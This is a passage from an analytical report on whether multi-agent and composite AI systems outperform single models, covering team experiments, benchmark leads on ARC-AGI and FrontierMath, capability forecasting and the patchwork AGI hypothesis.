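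Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations to compare a single agent with a team of three. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on policy. The three shared a token budget of four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's use per conversation. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44).

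In two of the 13 combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would win. Instead, the team lost by 13 points in one and 22 in the other. About three quarters of the team's average loss across all 13 came from conversations in which it ran out of budget. Yang and Shi then removed the budget limit for the two low-scoring combinations. One team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still lost by 10 points.

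This is a substantial failure for the rule, but the team was handicapped because its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools. It often gave orders that named nonexistent tools or used the wrong arguments. The database agent followed exactly only 25% of the orders to change data, while Yang and Shi had required 90%. Showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the full experiment. Replacing the simulated customer also changed the results, turning the one tie into a 10-point win for the team.

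Yang and Shi also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each action within one context, under the same token limit as the team. It did about as well as the ordinary single agent and beat the team by 24 and 8 points on the two low-scoring combinations, so planning and review didn't hold the team back. The likely causes are the division of work and the missing tool descriptions, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Conversations also suit teams badly, plausibly because customers reveal what they want a little at a time, so an orchestrator can't divide the work in advance as it could with a financial question.

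### How many agents?

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of one to 32 agents on eight web-development tasks, such as building an online shop. The title refers to Fred Brooks's argument that adding people to a software project can slow it down. As teams grew, token use per agent fell and then rose, with the lowest point near eight agents on most tasks and at six on one.

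Total token use rose with every increase in team size, so the low token use per agent at eight agents doesn't make eight the best size for a team. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens to build an application and a team of eight uses 60,000 per agent, the team looks 40% more efficient by this measure but uses 480,000 tokens in total. Tokens per agent also don't measure whether the application works. The result shows only that, with this workflow and model, coordination overhead per agent starts to grow beyond about eight agents.

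Kim and colleagues also found no team size that was best in all cases. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in the decentralized design. Under the study's budgets, the average number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) rose from 7 for a single agent to 44 for a hybrid team. They conclude that when a team has more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little to reason with.

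### Are models getting better at teamwork?

Team performance also depends on how well models work with others, and this skill seems to lag behind their other abilities. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, tested 41 openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, released between 2023 and 2025. They compared the models' scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge with their scores on tests of two social skills: inferring what other people believe or feel, and working out how to coordinate with a partner in simple games.

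| Models compared | Ordinary tests | Understanding others | Planning with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1 to Qwen 3, about 8 billion parameters | 23% to 64% | 44% to 55% | roughly flat, between 20% and 35% (through Qwen 2.5) |
| Qwen 1 to Qwen 2.5, about 72 billion parameters | 42% to 71% | 57% to 67% | little or no upward trend |

Percentage points on different tests aren't directly comparable, but the difference remains if we use odds instead. For the smaller models, the odds of a correct answer rose about sixfold on the ordinary tests but only a little over 50% on the tests of understanding. The Llama models followed a similar pattern.

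In these tests, one model answers questions about coordination, so the results may not predict how well a team completes real work. The largest model had 235 billion parameters, and all the models are at least a year old. Tests with interacting agents also found problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang, who reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models and found that more capable models weren't reliably more cooperative, even though helping a teammate had no downside and the instructions explicitly asked for it.

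If teamwork improves slowly, better models will mostly raise the single agent's score, and the team's relative advantage will shrink. But agents' weakness at teamwork could be temporary. Hu and colleagues point out that developers train models almost entirely to work alone and that very little training data captures interaction between agents. Companies that want to sell teams of agents have a strong reason to change this, so it would be risky to assume the flat trend will continue when planning several years ahead.

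### Does the benefit vanish or move to harder tasks?

Researchers have two explanations for why teams help less as models improve. One is that a stronger model needs a team less. Yang and Shi cite several studies in which the benefit shrank with better models, and Kim and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, look similar. The best team added 30 points for GPT-5 nano, 10 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for GPT-5.

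The other explanation is that the tasks have become too easy. Working alone, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of those software problems and GPT-5 solved 65%, so the stronger model had much less room to improve. On Terminal-Bench, where their single-agent scores were close, GPT-5 gained more. The best team raised GPT-5 nano from 25% to 30% and GPT-5 from 30% to 50%. Each score is based on 20 tasks, so these are gains of one task and four tasks, which are only suggestive.

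BrowseComp-Plus offers a slightly better comparison. Using the decentralized design throughout avoids picking the best design after seeing the results. That design raised the average score of the nine models in the original study from 31.8% to 34.7%, a gain of about 3 points. It raised the average of the three newer models from 38.3% to 46.0%, a larger gain of nearly 8 points, even though they started from a higher score. The second gain is only about two standard errors from zero, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that better models no longer benefit from working in teams.

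The 45% rule is compatible with a lasting benefit from teams, because it depends on how often an agent succeeds at a particular task, not on the model's general ability. If the rule is right, a better model makes teams unnecessary on today's tasks, but teams become useful on harder tasks that the new model completes perhaps 30% of the time. Composite systems would then keep reaching difficult tasks first, even though the benefit disappeared on every benchmark over time. Under the other view, stronger models would gain less from a team even on tasks where they still usually fail.

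Yang and Shi's data are too imprecise to distinguish between these views. They estimated how the team's gain changes with a model's ability, and measured ability on separate tasks to avoid the false slope described above. Their estimate was −0.41 points of gain per point of ability, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which is consistent with anything from a steep decline to a moderate increase.

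Showing that the benefit of using several agents is vanishing would require evidence that it shrinks over several generations of models when single-agent success is held constant. For example, if researchers chose tasks for each generation that a single agent completes 30% of the time, a team might add 15 percentage points for one generation, 8 for the next and none for the one after. The tasks would have to include work that divides naturally and has too much material for one context, where teams have the best chance of helping, so a decline on SWE-bench alone would not be enough.

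To show that the benefit of using several agents moves to harder tasks as models improve, researchers would have to choose a team design and a set of hard tasks before seeing the results. The team would then have to beat a single agent that has the same total budget and is free to plan and check its own work. After the next model makes those tasks easy, the advantage would have to reappear on harder ones. Finance Agent shows that a large gain is possible on suitable work, but a forecast of broad task performance would need similar gains on many other kinds of work, including tasks that are harder to divide among agents.

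## How long do composite systems stay ahead of single models?

We can measure how long a past lead lasted by finding when a single model first beat a composite system's record score on the same test. We should also record what each system cost to run, because a buyer with $40 to spend on each task may be able to reach that score months before a buyer with $1.

These comparisons are biased because developers tend to publish composite systems' results on tests where composition helps, and because the first system to pass a threshold is the best of many. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, for example, lists systems that developers have built for a series of puzzle tests. Between May and July 2026, new entries for one set of games scored from 5.2% to 100%. Dating the lead from the best entry makes the lead look longer than a typical developer could expect.

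Contamination (training on a test's puzzles or very similar ones) usually shortens composite systems' lead. The single model that catches up is newer, so it has had more opportunity to train on such puzzles. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the system correctly referred to the number 3 as green, although the prompt never mentioned colors. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the training data contained many of its puzzles.

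The lead also comes out too short if we mistake a product that samples several answers internally for a single model.

The table gives leads from 2025 and 2026. Many of the single-model dates come from There's An AI For That, a site that collects benchmark results.

| Test and threshold | Composite system | First single model above the threshold | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 29.4% | Jeremy Berman's program, 16 September 2025, about $30 a task | Gemini 3 Pro (31.1%), 18 November 2025, $0.81 a task | 63 days |
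| ARC-AGI-2, 54% | Poetiq's system, by early December 2025, $31 a task | Claude Opus 4.6 (69.2%), 5 February 2026 | 8 to 11 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-2, 72.9% | Johan Land's system, 3 February 2026, $38.99 a task | Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.1%), 19 February 2026, $0.96 a task | 16 days |
| ARC-AGI-2, 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 12 February 2026 | GPT-5.5 (85.0%), 23 April 2026 | 70 days |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 48% | Google's AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (97.6% on a corrected set), September 2026, or an earlier model | at most about 4 months |
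| ARC-AGI-3, 50.2% | Read-Grep-Bash Agent, 13 March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (62.7%), 3 September 2026, $26,098 in total | 174 days |
| ARC-AGI-3, 99.0% | baseline1, 15 July 2026, $400 in total | GPT-6 Astra in a different scaffold (99.9%), 3 September 2026, $18,817 in total | 50 days |

### A 20-point gain that lasted 16 days

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, with up to two guesses allowed.

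*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some calls give the model the grids as text, some give them as a picture, and others ask it to write a program that transforms them. If the early candidates agree, the system skips the more expensive calls. Three more GPT-5.2 calls act as judges. Each reads all the candidates and their reasoning together, then gives two points to the best and one to the second best. The system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

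Land chose judges over voting because, on the hardest puzzles, most candidates often have the same wrong answer. On the public puzzles, the system solved seven more of the 167 test grids with judges than it would have with a majority vote, and judging made up 13% of the total cost.

Land's system scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, 20 points above the 52.9% that the best of its models scored alone. But on 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro (SiliconANGLE, *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks*, 2026). According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, the model scored 77.1% at $0.96 per task, about a fortieth of what Land's system cost.

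The lead was this short partly because ARC Prize took seven weeks to announce Land's result. Land had submitted the system on 15 December, 66 days before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. Single models were also improving quickly on this test. Their best score rose from 31.1% to 77.1% in the 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, or about half a point a day. At that rate, single models would take about 40 days to make up a 20-point uplift, which falls between the 16-day lead counted from the announcement and the 66-day lead counted from the submission.

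Land built the system over several months using older models and submitted it four days after GPT-5.2 came out. A developer with a working design can therefore use a new model almost immediately. As with OpenAI's Pro modes, the lead lasts until the next big release. Land expects the gap between such a system and its best component to narrow as models improve.

### How the threshold and the definition change the lead

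The 54% case shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Poetiq's system has a model propose a solution and then revise it repeatedly in response to feedback. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task. On 11 December, GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task, about a point short. With a threshold of 52%, Poetiq's lead would have been about three weeks at most.

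GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% the same day. It counts as composite here because OpenAI's other Pro modes use parallel computation, but treating it as a single model would give a similarly short lead even at 54%.

Deep Think is harder to classify. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a score of 84.6%, verified by ARC Prize. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that this version was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hadn't yet released. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* likewise calls that model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's results. Google therefore already had the stronger model when it published the Deep Think score, so their release order is a poor guide to which system could pass 72.9% first.

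If Deep Think runs one very long chain of reasoning instead of several, it is a single model, and Land's lead over single models ended after nine days. An earlier version of Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens on a puzzle where Gemini 3 Pro used 96, but token counts don't settle the question because the total could come from one chain or many.

Composite systems may have held longer leads in the past. On ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, Ryan Greenblatt's system reached 43% in June 2024 by generating and refining thousands of programs per puzzle. OpenAI announced o3 six months later, and *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists a preview version at 75%, at $200 per task. At that price, the preview version may also have sampled many answers, in which case single models took longer than six months to catch up.

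### FrontierMath and a changed set of problems

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Google's AI co-mathematician, a composite system for research mathematics, scored 48% in May 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Between these two results, Epoch AI corrected the problem set. A system gets no credit for solving a problem correctly if the official answer is wrong, so the AI co-mathematician might have scored higher than 48% on the corrected set. Astra scored about twice the 48% threshold, so a weaker model could have passed it during the summer. Four months is therefore only a rough upper limit on how long the composite system stayed ahead.

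### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with short turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Single models started close to zero, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Composite systems did far better on the public demonstration games. The Read-Grep-Bash Agent, a coding agent that searches its record of the game and analyzes it with Python scripts, scored 50.2% in March. By July, baseline1 had reached 99.0%. It writes a Python simulation of the game, checks it and uses it to plan. No single model passed 50% until GPT-6 Astra did in September. This lead, from March to September, is the longest in the table.

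The lead is probably shorter than 174 days, though, because the composite scores are self-reported and come from the public games, whereas Astra's score comes from ARC Prize's semi-private games. The public games seem to be easier, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

The official scaffold also put the single models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. Without adding tools or a second agent, OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a method called compaction. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and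 cut its output tokens to a sixth.

ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
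| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The better scaffold was also cheaper, because the model didn't have to repeat its earlier reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered.

The right column to use as the single-model score depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the matching score for Astra is 62.7%. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that different settings for different providers are acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

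It seems best to count the Provider Adapter score as a single-model result when dating a lead, since the scaffold runs one sequence and only manages the model's memory. The lead at 99% is then 50 days. If only the Standard harness counts, Astra hasn't reached 99%, and the lead had lasted 84 days by 7 October. Much of the gain from memory in earlier composite systems may have come from fixing a problem that the official scaffold created. But memory probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with both settings on, two weeks after baseline1's 99.0%.

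Contamination may also have helped the single models here. The Decoder notes that ARC-AGI-3 and its format were already public when Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games without using the actual test.

Composite systems can cost less than single models. baseline1 cost a reported $400 for the 25 public games, perhaps because a Python program can search through possible moves at almost no cost. All of Astra's runs exceeded the stated limit of $10,000 per run on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so Astra didn't end either lead for a buyer with that budget.

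### A forecast of the gap, one year later

All of these leads were measured in hindsight. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast the scores of simple and elaborate agents separately, so we can check whether they predicted the gap correctly.

They used two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

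$$\text{Elo} = cx + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \cdot \text{Elo} + f)$$

Here $x$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the other letters are constants fitted to past results. The middle step lets a forecaster use data from many models that were never tested on the benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on 38 older models to choose one. They fitted each method to the earlier models, predicted the scores of the later ones and calculated the root mean square error. One alternative to Elo was PC-1, a single number that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks.

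| Middle step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An error of 0.095 is 9.5 percentage points. PC-1 did slightly better, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo because almost every leading model had a rating. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

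"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. One was for a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and the other used the best public results from any scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The paper predicted that scores in January 2026 would be 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best.

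TechInformed reported that Google listed a score of 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Compared with that score, which is a close match for what the higher forecast predicted, the forecast was about six points too high, or less if a composite system outscored Gemini. This is within the typical backtest error and is a good result for a forecast made 11 months ahead.

The lower forecast was much too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites a score of 59.9% for GPT-5 mini on a leaderboard where models get only a command line. OpenAI released this small model in August 2025, so even a cheap model in a very simple scaffold had exceeded the forecast months early. If Google also used a simple scaffold for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the forecast was about 27 points too low, nearly three times the typical backtest error.

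The forecasts also imply a lead. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best scaffolds to reach 90% around March 2026 and simple ones in January 2028, 22 months later. Their curve for simple scaffolds reaches 80.6% in about spring 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score about 14 months earlier, again assuming a simple scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best systems fairly well but greatly underestimated how quickly simpler ones would catch up. They had warned that this could happen, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models released before developers began training models to reason at length.

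Flaws in the benchmark make these grades less certain. Epoch AI rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and previously estimated that 5–10% of its problems contain errors, so 87% may be close to the highest meaningful score. Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold on 12 February 2026, which raised scores significantly, so its results from before and after that date aren't comparable. The forecasts were for the month before the upgrade. The benchmark's problems come from public software projects, so newer models may have seen the solutions in training, which could explain part of the 27-point miss.

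### How parts move into the model

Single models often catch up because developers train them to do what composite systems did. Someone finds a procedure that improves results, such as trying several approaches and checking each one, and running it on many tasks produces examples of successful work. A developer can then train the next model on those examples, or reward it for correct answers, until it follows the procedure by itself in one sequence. Schiestle and Imbrie call this "system-to-model innovation".

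One example is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2016. It had one neural network that suggested moves, another that estimated who was winning, and a program that searched through possible continuations. In late 2017, DeepMind replaced the two networks with one that did both jobs. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat AlphaGo 100 games to none. It surpassed its predecessors after 72 hours of training on a machine with four of Google's AI chips, whereas AlphaGo had trained for months and used 48 chips. But AlphaGo Zero still used the search program, so the single network had replaced only part of the composite system.

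Chain-of-thought prompting followed a similar path. In 2022, researchers showed that models solve more problems when a prompt makes them reason step by step. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to do this without such a prompt. A fixed prompt doesn't make a model a composite system by the rule used here, but the example shows how a technique from outside the model can become part of its training. That took about two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed OpenAI much faster, announcing its own reasoning model in November 2024.

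Single models can now catch up with composite systems in months. In November 2025, the first version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $77.16 per task. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% for less than a dollar per task. VentureBeat reports that Google built techniques from the Deep Think series into the new model, though we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them.

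ARC Prize expects general methods for refining answers to move "behind the API", so that customers get them without building anything. The result could still be a composite system, because the provider could run the same loop of calls on its own servers. ARC Prize also expects systems that use specialist knowledge and verifiers outside the model to keep setting records on particular tasks.

Some parts of a composite system can't move completely into the model. Training can teach a model to check its own work, but it can't supply a file that someone wrote this morning or the guarantee that comes from running a program. OneGen, another of Schiestle and Imbrie's examples, uses one model both to find documents and to write answers from them, but it still needs the external document collection. Composite systems should therefore keep some of their uplift on work that depends on current information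 or exact checks.

Because of absorption, composite systems can also have a substantial effect on timelines even when their lead is short. If developers learn from composite designs how to train the next model, single models reach broad task performance sooner too. The historical trend for single models already includes this effect, so extending the trend assumes that developers will keep finding new techniques to absorb.

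### What happens if the uplift changes?

Absorption could reduce the uplift of composite systems over time, while better designs or stronger component models could increase it.

Suppose the best single model is 30 index points below a threshold and gains 15 points a year, so it gets there in two years. The best composite system scores 6 points more today, and its uplift changes by $c$ points a year. It has 24 points to go and gains $15 + c$ a year, so its lead in years is

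$$L = 2 - \frac{24}{15 + c}.$$

| Change in uplift | Composite system reaches the threshold | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 2 points a year | after 22.2 months | 1.8 months |
| Stays at 6 points | after 19.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Grows by 2 points a year | after 16.9 months | 7.1 months |

If the uplift fell by 3 points a year, it would disappear just as the single model reached the threshold, leaving no lead.

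Whether the uplift grows or shrinks matters more when the threshold is further away. If the threshold were 60 points away, a constant uplift would still give a lead of 4.8 months, and a growing one would give 9.9 months. A shrinking uplift would give no lead, because it would run out after three years and the single model would take four to reach the threshold.

The gain from using a composite system instead of a single model seems to have grown for OpenAI's Pro modes but shrunk on ARC-AGI-2. The single models started from different ARC-AGI-2 scores, so we compare the odds of solving a puzzle. Poetiq's system multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's odds by 2.6, Land's multiplied GPT-5.2's by 2.4, and Deep Think multiplied Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 1.6. The three systems differ in design and budget, so the decline may have nothing to do with the models getting stronger.

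A constant uplift is a reasonable central assumption for a threshold a year or two away, but the possible leads at more distant thresholds vary too widely for a single central figure to be much use.

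## Could a network of agents reach general competence before any single model?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general intelligence would first appear as a large collection of AI services. Writers on advanced AI have usually pictured it as one agent that can do nearly anything. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, with limited resources. Together, *comprehensive AI services* would do everything people can do, including developing new services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He called this approach the short path to superintelligence.

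A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, applied a similar idea to agents built on language models. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general on its own. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do.

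If we ignore cost, the best possible network of agents, like any composite system, can't reach general competence later than the best single model. People disagree about whether it would get there much earlier.

### The steps of the argument

The case for patchwork AGI has four steps:

1. AI agents have uneven skills, so different agents succeed at different tasks.
2. For most tasks, a specialist is cheaper than the most capable general model, so companies will build many specialists.
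3. Agents can find one another, divide a task and pass work along.
4. The group can therefore do tasks that no member can do alone, and with enough members it covers everything people routinely do.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income from the filings, a third runs code to analyze the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary.

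Drexler describes how a system could find the right service for each task. It would represent every task and service as a list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space, and send each task to the nearest services. Search methods from 2017 could already find the 100 nearest points among more than ten million within milliseconds. Each service would cover a region of this space. If no service covered a task, the request would go to a slower, more resource-intensive service that builds a new tool for it. If that failed too, an AI research system would search for a new design.

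Drexler also argues from human organizations. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, engineers and people who deal with customers. They can learn their jobs separately because each job requires little knowledge of the others, and the manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each one knows. Drexler expects the same to hold for AI, so he sees broad ability as something people build from narrower abilities.

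### What ten agents cover together

The argument depends on how much overlap there is in the tasks the agents can't do. Suppose each of ten agents can do 60% of tasks. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them can do a given task is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, so together they cover 99.99% of tasks. If they are ten copies that fail on the same tasks, they still cover only 60%.

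Real agents are somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to suppose that a share $u$ of tasks defeats every agent and that gaps are independent on the rest. If each agent covers a share $c$ of all tasks, then $n$ agents cover

$$(1-u)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{c}{1-u}\right)^n\right].$$

The table shows the result when each agent covers 60%.

| Tasks that defeat every agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 10 agents |
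|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 94% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| 30% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% (identical agents) | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Most of the gain comes from the first two or three agents. After that, the tasks that no agent can do limit the network's performance, so they matter more to a forecast than the number of agents.

At least one of the 175 software systems mentioned earlier solved each issue in SWE-bench Verified except for 26 of the 500, a combined coverage of 95%. This is encouraging for the patchwork hypothesis, especially since some of the 26 may be impossible because of errors in the benchmark. But the 95% includes lucky successes, and a network would need a way to choose which system to trust on each issue.

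A network's success rate depends heavily on how well it matches tasks to agents. If ten agents can each do 60% of tasks and their gaps are independent, together they cover 99.99% of tasks. But if the system assigns each task at random, it still succeeds only 60% of the time. If it identifies a capable agent 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random, it succeeds 92% of the time.

Agents can have different gaps in ability even though many of them run on the same few models. Tomašev and colleagues point to scaffolds as a reason. Developers usually design a scaffold for one domain, and instructions that help in that domain can make the agent worse in others, so agents become specialists even if they share a model. They also differ in their tools and access to data.

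Differences in access support the hypothesis less than differences in skill do. In the financial report example, a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a Python interpreter might do all the work. The controlled comparisons of agent teams showed that dividing financial research can still help a lot, but those teams had the same tools as the single agent, so the gain didn't come from combining specialists.

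*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt, which is that specialization in today's groups of agents is often superficial. Developers give one general model different prompts, or the agents sort out roles among themselves. The efficiency gains therefore often come from working in parallel, which can finish a job sooner but doesn't extend the range of jobs the group can do unless the single agent was short of time or context. The researchers consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve more than the sum of its members.

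Genewein and colleagues' report also concerns a different transition, from AGI to *superintelligence* (a system more capable than large human organizations). It treats groups of agents as one possible route, but those agents are already general. The report describes relatively broad agreement that current methods are insufficient for human-level AGI, and lists missing abilities such as learning continually from experience and making robust decisions in interactive settings. If every available agent lacks one of these abilities, that gap belongs in the share $u$ that more agents can't reduce. A network can partly make up for missing memory by keeping shared notes, but notes help more with facts than with skills that take practice.

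### Do specialists stay cheaper?

According to Tomašev and colleagues, the most capable model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialists, and progress comes to depend on software that connects them.

But general models are getting cheaper quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 13-fold a year. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a specialist may still be slightly cheaper than a general model. That is plausible, but a small saving may not justify the trouble of using another agent.

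Suppose a general agent costs $2 per task, a specialist costs $0.20, and connecting and testing the specialist costs $5,000. The specialist pays for itself after about 2,800 tasks. If both per-task prices fall tenfold, the saving per task shrinks from $1.80 to $0.18, and recovering the $5,000 takes about 28,000 tasks. Unless the cost of connecting agents falls as fast as the cost of running them, specialists will be worth adding only for the most common work.

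As with cheaper scaffolds, a lower price is weak evidence of when AI could *first* reach broad task performance. Specialists would bring that date forward only if they gave a network skills that no general model has at any price.

### The claim that coordination is the missing part

Some researchers argue that single models have a basic limitation that coordination between agents can overcome. In *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) begin with a problem they call the Average Trap. Training a single model on many tasks minimizes its average error, so the model has to compromise if different tasks need different parameter values.

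Suppose one task works best with a parameter set to 0, another works best with it set to 2, and the error on each is the squared distance from its ideal value. A single model minimizes its total error by setting the parameter to 1, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. Two specialists would have no error. This penalty disappears if the single model is large enough to recognize which task it faces and behave differently on each. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how large the model is and how much the tasks conflict, and the proof does not establish either for real models.

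Liao and colleagues also compare how error falls with more training data. Let $D$ be the number of dimensions of the whole problem and $d$ the number of dimensions of the hardest sub-task. With $N$ training examples and $K$ specialists, they estimate that the errors shrink as

$$\text{single model: } N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad \text{routed specialists: } K N^{-1/d}.$$

If $D = 20$, $d = 5$ and $K = 10$, and we ignore constants, the single model's error with a million examples is 0.50 and the specialists' is 0.63. With a billion examples, the single model's error is 0.35 and the specialists' is 0.16. In this framework, the specialists' advantage keeps growing with more data and eventually becomes very large.

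The comparison favors the specialists, though, because it assumes that somebody has already divided the problem into simple parts and that a router sends each input to the right specialist. The single model has to learn the whole space without being given this structure. Real training data contains the same structure for both, and a single model can learn some of it.

Liao and colleagues analyze the router separately. It makes more errors as the number of specialists, $K$, grows, so they conclude that there is a best number of agents, beyond which routing errors outweigh the benefits of specialization. In their formula as written, however, the specialists' own error also grows with $K$, so the best number is above one only if dividing the work more finely makes the hardest sub-task simpler.

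Routing also doesn't require several agents. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts networks use the same principle, and such a network counts as a single model when developers train it as a whole. Drexler's most striking example of AI dividing labor is also a single model, a 2017 translation network whose internal experts came to specialize in different features of language during training. Both examples support specialization, but they also show that it can happen within a single model.

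Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, sees a different limitation. In this account, a language model is a store of patterns, and it needs a layer on top with four functions:

- drawing out the patterns relevant to the task
- checking whether the reasoning supports the answer
- remembering commitments and undoing mistakes
- deciding when to answer, revise or refuse

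Chang's proposed system performs these functions with several agents that debate under regulation, along with judges and a shared memory.

A little context can strongly redirect a model. In one of Chang's experiments, every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition. Chang also reports that GPT-5.1 gave in to misleading pressure in 11.4% of cases, and that more capable GPT-5 models did so more often.

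These results support the view that models need better control, but the control doesn't have to come from other agents. One agent can keep notes, check its reasoning and decline to answer within a single sequence. In the customer-service experiments described earlier, a single agent that planned and reviewed its own actions did better than a team. Developers can also train these habits into a model, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. Chang replies that such training produces only a fluent imitation of deliberation. Researchers can test this with newer models. If Chang is right, the tendency to give in should keep rising with ability.

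### The pull towards one agent

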